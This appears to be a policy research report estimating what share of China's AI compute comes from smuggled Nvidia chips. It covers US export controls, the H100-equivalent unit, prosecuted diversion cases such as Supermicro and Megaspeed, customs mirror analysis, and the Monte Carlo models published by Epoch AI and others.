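# Smuggled Chips as a Share of China's AI Compute

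## What counts as China's AI compute and how it is measured

AI models need large amounts of computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised processors called AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the best of these chips to China. Chinese companies still have four ways to get compute. They can buy foreign chips that US rules permit, buy chips made in China, rent chips in data centres abroad, or buy banned chips smuggled into the country.

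The amount of AI compute smuggled into China can only be estimated. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, imply that they make up about a quarter of the compute inside the country. Both fractions depend on which chips are counted in the total and how weaker chips are compared with stronger ones.

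### AI chips and why analysts count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train AI models and to run them afterwards (inference). The US company Nvidia makes the best-known ones, including the H100. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, which makes the Ascend series. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that a finished chip combines a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and the advanced packaging that joins them. A shortage of any of the three holds up production of finished chips.

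The total stock of chips is a reasonable proxy for a country's AI capacity because training and inference both draw on it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the compute needed to train the most advanced models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and inference could take up to two-thirds of all compute in 2026. A company short of chips has to train smaller models, wait longer for them or serve fewer users. Chips bought several years ago still add to capacity. Google executives have said that even the company's eight-year-old chips are fully in use.

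Another reason is that the foreign companies that sell AI chips to China are public, so analysts can work out much of what they sold from their filings, but not how many chips were smuggled.

A country's stock of chips measures how much computing it could do, which may differ considerably from how much it does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, records who owns chips but not how the owners use them. Google and Meta, for instance, spend a significant part of their compute on recommending content and advertisements. A national total therefore does not measure the compute available to that country's leading AI labs.

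### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, introduced the chip controls on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced computing chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant rejecting them. BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance of its citizens. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, which limits what Chinese factories can produce.

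A chip fell under the 2022 control if it combined high arithmetic performance with fast connections to other chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, gives the connection threshold as 600 gigabytes per second. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could sell China versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections and roughly the same arithmetic performance. These sales, under the names A800 and H800, were legal for about a year.

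BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It had concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17 of that year, relied on two other measures:

- Total processing performance is the chip's peak operations per second, weighted by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a full licence.
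- Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic dies. A data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more needs a full licence from a score of only 1,600. The purpose was to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips.

Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the new test would cover the A800 and H800. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that the rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS was worried about chips reaching China through third countries.

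Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but high memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI notes that sales did not resume.

The largest loosening came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth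 below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that US customers will still have enough supply, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. The presumption of denial remains for chips re-exported from a third country. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, also remains banned in practice.

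Few H200s reached China after the US approved their export. In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) cited a US official who said only a "very small quantity" had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by November 18, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

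### Four sources of compute, and what smuggling means

ChinaTalk divides China's compute by how Chinese users came to have it:

- legal foreign chips, such as the A100s that China bought before October 2022 and the H20s that it bought before April 2025;
- smuggled chips, mostly powerful Nvidia models under export control;
- domestic chips, from Huawei and a dozen or so smaller Chinese companies;
- remote access, meaning chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use over a network, usually by renting them.

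In-country compute includes all legal, smuggled and domestic chips physically in mainland China. Accessible compute also includes remote access. ChinaTalk's central figures add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country (the next part explains the unit) and 2.8 million accessible. Its figure of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is a quarter of the smaller total and about a sixth of the larger one, so any statement about the smuggled share needs to specify which total is used.

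A third boundary is ownership, and anyone who overlooks it can misread a published total for China. The China category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips sold to companies based in the People's Republic. It excludes smuggled chips and attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

In this report, smuggled chips are finished chips or servers physically moved into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI splits the process into two steps. Diversion is when chips leave the legitimate supply chain, for example when a front company in Southeast Asia orders servers and sends them on. Resale is the sale of those chips to users inside China. Selling controlled chips is not illegal within China, which helps explain why reporters have found vendors there advertising them fairly openly.

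Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on its model, when it was shipped and where it is. An H800 that reached Shanghai in the summer of 2023 was a lawful import, but one shipped a year later without a licence was smuggled. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys H100s without the required licence, it breaks US rules, but the chips are not smuggled in this sense while they stay in Malaysia. Chips that a Chinese lab rents from a foreign cloud company do not count either. US rules generally permitted such rentals until November 19, 2026, when the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) took effect.

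### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would be close to useless, since an H20 and a B200 would each count as one. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both convert chips into H100-equivalents, written H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. "Dense" means the figure leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers often advertise. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance.

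A B200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, based on ChinaTalk's conversion of 1,495,352 H20s into 223,658 H100e. By this measure, smuggling one B200 brings in as much compute as legally importing about 17 H20s. The other conversions below also follow from ChinaTalk's unit counts and totals.

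| Chip | H100e per 1,000 chips | How China mainly gets or got it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | about 315 | legal purchase before October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,000 | legal purchase before the 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H20 | about 150 | legal purchase before April 2025 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,500 | smuggling, or rental abroad |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 336 | domestic production |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 768 | domestic production |

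The formula has only one input per chip, so it leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. It has no term for memory capacity or memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference, despite its low score. The formula also leaves out connection speed, so the H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia deliberately slowed its connections. Software, a particular concern for Huawei's chips, is not counted either. Nor is reliability, which matters for smuggled chips because chips burn out and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones. A different unit would change the smuggled share, but most published estimates use H100e.

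### Stocks, flows and ranges

The stock is all the compute acquired up to a given date, and the flow is the amount acquired during one period. Epoch AI's central estimates for smuggled compute are flows of 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, and a stock of 663,000 at the end of 2025. An export ban can stop a flow immediately, but it doesn't reduce the stock, so the H20s bought before April 2025 still count toward China's total. The stock estimates don't subtract chips that have since failed. They can also include chips that aren't yet installed, because Epoch AI's sales data mostly record a chip when its maker delivers it to the immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more.

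Two of the three smuggling figures, 159,000 and 480,000, add up to 639,000, which is less than the third figure, 663,000. The gap comes from how Epoch AI produces them. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation, a method for calculating with uncertain inputs. The estimator gives each uncertain input a range and specifies which values within it are more likely. A computer then draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (200,000 times in ChinaTalk's case). This produces a distribution of possible answers.

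Suppose investigators have traced 100,000 smuggled chips, and the detection rate (the fraction of smuggling that comes to light) could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25%. The total would be 125,000 chips at a rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%, so the estimates extend much further above the middle than below it. Medians of lopsided distributions like this one do not generally add up, and the median of a two-year total can exceed the sum of the two yearly medians. ChinaTalk added its figures for the two years, 140,000 and 312,000, to get 452,000, which is probably a little low.

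Epoch AI rounds its result to a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Half of the simulated totals fell below the median, 5% fell below 290,000, and 5% exceeded 1.6 million. The median is the best single number to quote, but the true figure could plausibly be 400,000 or a million.

The 90% figure is also only as reliable as the input ranges the estimator chose. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until news broke of a US criminal case accusing people at the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell about $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

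## Evidence of smuggling from traced shipments and customs records

Public evidence of chip smuggling comes from criminal cases, journalists' investigations and trade records. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's April 2026 list of alleged diversions. Both cases have developed further since then.

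The table lists the main cases. The chip counts and conversions are Epoch AI's, except for the 240,000-chip figure, which comes from a later press report. Some rows may describe the same chips, so adding them up could count those chips twice.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Value | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion | one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
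| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | about $1.7 billion | disputed: Nvidia says it later found nearly all of them |
| Shipments linked to a Megaspeed executive | about 240,000 | unknown | at least $7.5 billion | press report based on two people |
| Sales inside China, April to July 2025 | about 24,000 | about 44,000 | over $1 billion at resale prices | press report |
| Aperia (Singapore) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | $250 million | chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
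| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | not given | plea deal |

### The Supermicro prosecution

Supermicro is a US company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and claimed to be the end user.

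The $2.5 billion covers all the servers Company-1 bought, some of which may not have reached China. Prosecutors give a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. But the indictment also alleges that Company-1 could not use or even store so many servers, and that most of them went to China. Because "most" means more than $1.25 billion worth, Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

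Some outside evidence supports the claim that the servers did not stay where they were delivered. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running $2.5 billion worth of servers would take over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The prosecutors' figures are in dollars, so the number of chips is an estimate. Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s, which gives 80,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each. At the same average price and mix of chips, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. The true figure for those weeks may differ because the mix changed as B200s became available.

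The case has not yet gone to trial. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The company fired several employees after an internal investigation and says senior management knew nothing of the transactions (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

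On December 8, 2026, U.S. prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant, accusing him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives. Shao allegedly financed Megaspeed's purchases of servers and helped coordinate shipping them to China (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). One alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

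The new charges complicate the count. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, noting that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies. The servers that Shao ordered add to the total only if they are not among the $2.5 billion worth already counted.

### Megaspeed and its missing chips

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Chinese companies, which counts as remote access, not smuggling. The smuggling allegation concerns chips that were missing from those data centres.

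According to Bloomberg's reporting, which both Epoch AI and Grunewald use, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI assumes four-fifths of the missing chips are B200s, so the 50,000 chips come to as much as 111,000 H100e.

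Nvidia now disputes that so many chips are missing. After visits to more of Megaspeed's warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it has not published the number it found there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

The audit may be unreliable. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald. Nvidia also sold the chips, so it has an interest in the audit's result, and no independent count is public. But even if an audit finds chips missing, it does not show where they went. Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of the 50,000 reached China.

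US authorities said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and in November 2026 they confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). That month Megaspeed announced an audit of its inventory to account for all its restricted chips (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). The Associated Press called the December indictment the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling, though the company is not one of the three defendants (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026).

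Even a complete inventory may not settle whether chips were smuggled. Prosecutors allege that Shao's own companies placed orders on Megaspeed's behalf, and chips in servers bought that way may not be among the 136,000 that Megaspeed is known to have imported. Nvidia's account of those 136,000 chips and the prosecutors' allegations about other chips could therefore both be true.

### Two large totals from press reports

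In November 2026 The Information reported a much larger figure. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald, who recounts the report, notes that nobody knows how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

Epoch AI's April list of alleged diversions contains about 157,000 chips. Depending on how many of those are also among the 240,000, the report would add between 83,000 and 240,000 chips to the list, and the upper figure would more than double the publicly alleged total. The report's price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible and matches the one in Epoch AI's Supermicro estimate. But the report relies on two unnamed people whose account no court has tested, so for now it deserves less weight than the Supermicro figure.

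The other total, from the buyers' end of the trade, comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in the roughly three months after the US restricted the H20 that April. The B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the sales. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, assuming 55% of them were B200s.

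Those sales fall in the same months as the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment, and they could be largely the same machines. The $510 million is at the manufacturer's prices. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times as much, so the same servers would have sold for about $770 million to $1 billion inside China. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products but also found servers from Dell and Asus, so the overlap is probably not complete. Adding the two figures could still count thousands of chips twice.

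### Smaller cases and individual shipments

The smaller cases add few chips, but some rest on firmer evidence. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a scheme run through a sham property company had sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut reports that law enforcement disrupted the group's two other attempts, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

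Some of the largest sums in court papers are for chips that were never smuggled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a plan to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. According to Gerut, one order in that case was for 750 servers at $170 million. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Epoch AI leaves such failed attempts out of its list.

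C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for perhaps 430 chips at $31,000 each. Chinese government records also show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

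These totals are tiny compared with the Supermicro case. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. Shipment records are good evidence that a smuggling route exists, but they don't reliably show how many chips move along it.

The descriptions in such records can also be unreliable. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, traced two consignments that a Malaysian logistics firm exported in February and March 2025. One was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but no such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards and the H100 is a data-centre chip. An analyst has to decide whether the box held an H100, a gaming card or something else.

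In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If they were outside mainland China, they would not count as smuggled in the sense used here.

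### Mirror trade statistics and Malaysia

Court cases and news reports can only cover smuggling that somebody has noticed. Trade statistics offer a way to look for the rest, because two governments record the same shipment. The exporting country's customs office should list it as an export and the importing country's as an import. Comparing the two is called mirror analysis, and it works as follows:

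1. Choose a product category that both countries use. Customs offices share an international system of product codes, which includes categories for computers and their parts.
2. Take the importing country's figure for goods from the other country, and the exporting country's figure for goods sent the other way, over the same period.
3. Subtract the exports from the imports. Import figures usually run somewhat higher even when nothing is wrong, because they normally include freight and insurance.
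4. Look for ordinary explanations of whatever gap remains before treating any of it as smuggling.

As an invented example, suppose China recorded $3 billion of server imports from Malaysia in one year, while Malaysia recorded only $2 billion of server exports to China. The $1 billion gap would be more than freight and insurance would normally explain.

Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction. A seller who breaks US export rules has a reason to keep China out of the Malaysian paperwork. The Chinese buyer has less to hide from Chinese customs, because selling the chips inside China is legal. But there are also innocent explanations:

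- China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Singapore.
- Malaysia may leave goods that only pass through its free-trade zones out of its ordinary export figures.
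- The two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, for example as a complete server in one country and as computer parts in the other.
- Many servers contain no restricted chips. Some hold only ordinary processors, and servers with H20s were legal exports to China until April 2025.

The first explanation is a serious possibility for Malaysia because it has a large server industry. TrendForce (2025) reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had been assembling server racks in the state of Johor since 2023. Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of these servers could reach China lawfully through a third country.

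Malaysia's imports are ambiguous for a similar reason. It bought a record $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in April 2025 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, according to Taiwanese government data in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Import figures alone cannot show whether the surge came from chips moving on to China, as observers inferred, or from the data centres that global technology companies were building in Malaysia at the time. A mirror comparison would be better evidence, because it would start from servers that Chinese customs recorded as arriving.

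The number of chips represented by a gap like the one in the example depends on the assumed price. At the $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro estimate, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips, or 56,000 H100e assuming the same mix of chip models. At the resale prices implied by Epoch AI's conversion of the Financial Times figure, it would buy about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Both results assume that the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers, and they would be half as large if only half of it did.

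Adding a mirror gap for Malaysia to the cases above could count some servers twice. Megaspeed has data centres in Malaysia, and some of the servers that reporters and prosecutors have described may have passed through the country. The gap would be most useful as a check on the large cases, because it would not depend on witnesses or prosecutors.

### Malaysia after the permit rule

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). In July Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin.

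Later seizures show that smuggling attempts continued. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officers at Malaysia's main airport stopped 30 servers on October 15, 2026. Officials linked them to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers. They said only that the destination was "another Asian country". In November, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 917 would hold about 7,300.

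The two airport seizures totaled 102 servers, which would hold about 800 chips at eight per server, roughly a hundredth of the number in the Supermicro case. It is hard to tell from these seizures whether the permit rule has reduced smuggling. The small number of seizures could mean that few chips still move through Malaysia or that customs officers catch few of them. Smugglers could also have shifted to routes through other countries.

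### Nvidia's view of the scale

Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware reported alongside Lava's finding. A spokesperson told Gerut that as AI systems become larger and more complex, "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. The spokesperson also called enforcement "rigorous and effective" and said that Nvidia's due diligence had led to prosecutions.

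Large clusters need maintenance and replacement parts, so a lack of support could limit how much work smuggled chips can do, but it isn't evidence of how many there are. Buyers who pay up to twice the manufacturer's price evidently expect the chips to work.

Nvidia could be right about its own business without settling the question about China. Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but it would be roughly a third of China's.

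## How the number of smuggled chips is estimated

Three public models estimate the total number of smuggled chips, including those from undetected smuggling. Because the total can't be measured directly, each model assigns ranges to a few reported numbers and multiplies them in a Monte Carlo simulation. Their medians for 2024 are close, between about 136,000 and 169,000 chips, but the models rely heavily on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

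### Counting sellers inside China

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, built the model that the other two start from. They published it through the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, and it covers only 2024. Most of the result comes from one multiplication:

chips smuggled in a year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per month × 12

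The vendor count is based on a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number when they searched three Chinese platforms. Some of these sellers may have had no chips or run several storefronts, and other sellers may never advertise. The model therefore uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors, roughly half to double the count. It assumes each vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

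The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, which gives 117,000 chips a year. The volume range affects the estimate far more than the vendor count, because its top is nearly 60 times its bottom. The bottom is plausible, since the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, or 17 a month. They went higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations might have escaped notice. That is reasonable, but 75 vendors at the reported average would have sold only 15,000 chips, so most of the 2024 estimate depends on a judgement about large sellers.

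The model also includes cloud companies that act as fronts. Grunewald and Fist assume there are one to ten of them in South and Southeast Asia, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them on to China. They put a 75% chance on small vendors being the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance on both routes operating, and a 5% chance on the whole framework being wrong. The median estimate is about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000.

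The 20% now looks low, because the alleged Supermicro scheme, with its single buyer of some 80,000 chips, resembles a large front much more than a small vendor. But Grunewald and Fist warn that they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties, which would push their estimate too high.

There are two rough checks on the total. A search found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips. Separately, a Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Fake listings could inflate the first number, and neither number measures a year's sales, so they support little more than the order of magnitude of the total.

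### Extending the estimate to 2025

Aqib Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk covers all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. For 2024, Zakaria took Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100, reasoning that smugglers have little incentive to carry weaker chips. But about a third of the chips in Grunewald and Fist's model are A100s, so Epoch AI converts their 2024 result to only 103,000 H100e, about 37,000 less than ChinaTalk's starting figure.

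For 2025, Zakaria ran a new simulation that accounted for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times report of $1 billion in sales. Zakaria later raised the simulation's lower bound because of the Supermicro charges, which increased the median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents and the two-year total to 452,000.

That jump suggests that the simulation had left too little room for large schemes that nobody had yet reported. If the prosecutors are right, the servers were already in China when the simulation produced its estimate of 240,000, and only public knowledge changed. Raising the lower bound to fit this one case doesn't correct the estimate for other large schemes that are still unreported.

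The 90% interval for 2025, 176,000 to 565,000, is almost certainly too narrow. It spans a factor of about three, while the 2024 interval that Zakaria borrowed spans a factor of about 45, even though public information about the number of vendors was thinner in 2025. The combined interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, is wider than the yearly intervals justify because it adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends. That would be right only if a high number in one year always came with a high number in the other.

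### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the diversion of chips abroad and once from their resale in China. The diversion side starts from 282,000 H100e of alleged cases and makes three adjustments:

1. It gives the big cases their own ranges: half to all of the Supermicro servers, and none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
2. It applies a general discount for inaccurate reports. The median assumption is that 80% of what they allege is right, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.
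3. It divides by the detection rate, which has a median of about 25%.

In short:

total = (alleged compute × fraction that holds up) ÷ detection rate

This example shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate, which is applied last. At the midpoints of their ranges, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed 55,000. The smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 190,000. Multiplying by the 80% discount factor gives 152,000. The table shows the result of dividing this by three detection rates, and the results of the same calculation if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

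| Detection rate | Total H100e, Megaspeed at its midpoint | Total H100e, without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 25% | 608,000 | 435,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 136,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate for the diversion side is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is a little below the 608,000 in the table, probably because a simulation with lopsided ranges does not give exactly the product of the midpoints. Most of the uncertainty on this side comes from the detection rate, since the table's first and last rows differ only in that rate and are close to the ends of the interval.

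Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI used the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) as guides. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also notes that investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments, including ones they could not have stopped.

The true rate is probably lower. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and BIS spent only $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. Detection also takes time. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the public heard of the case, so much of the smuggling from late 2025 had little time to become known by April 2026.

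The detection rate could be higher because big schemes are hard to hide, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the alleged compute. If the rates for tax evasion and fraud count offenders rather than money, they could understate the share of chips that investigators find. But those two cases might dominate the list because small smugglers rarely get caught, and there is no way to tell from the list alone which explanation is right.

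Epoch AI gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The footnote's median of 24.5% matches that of a lognormal distribution (one that is symmetric on a multiplicative scale) running from 10% to 60%, so the simulation probably uses the narrower range. In the worked example, a top rate of 60% instead of 80% would raise the lowest total from 190,000 to about 250,000.

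### Sizing the resale market

The resale side follows Grunewald and Fist's multiplication of vendors by volume, with one more step at the end:

total = (vendors × chips sold per vendor) ÷ share of the trade that goes through brokers

For 2024, Epoch AI keeps the range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, it widens the range to 20–200 because fewer reports included numbers and the market could have grown or shrunk. The range for annual volume per vendor is 204 to 12,000 chips, the same as in the earlier model.

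For the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, the model allows for much larger sellers, with the 99th percentile of seller size at 40,000 chips a year. This is because of one seller, Gate of the Era, which reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Using resale prices, Epoch AI converts that to about 9,600 chips in a quarter, or 38,000 a year.

The main technical change is that Epoch AI's simulation combines a market-wide factor, which moves all vendors' volumes together, with individual variation. Drawing one average volume and applying it to every vendor makes the whole market huge in some runs and tiny in others. If each vendor's volume is drawn separately, large and small sellers cancel out and the total barely changes between runs.

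This choice also tends to raise the median total. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution with the range above, the median vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year, but a few very large vendors raise the average to about 2,700. Multiplying by 75 vendors gives about 120,000 chips using the median and 200,000 using the average. The more independently the vendors' volumes vary, the closer the median total gets to the higher figure.

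Finally, some Chinese companies arrange their own imports instead of using brokers, whom reporters could find. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of chips pass through brokers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, so it divides the total by 0.82, which raises it by about a fifth. It bases this assumption partly on the fact that all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. This is weak evidence, because companies that smuggle for themselves don't have to advertise for customers as brokers do, so their cases are less likely to become known.

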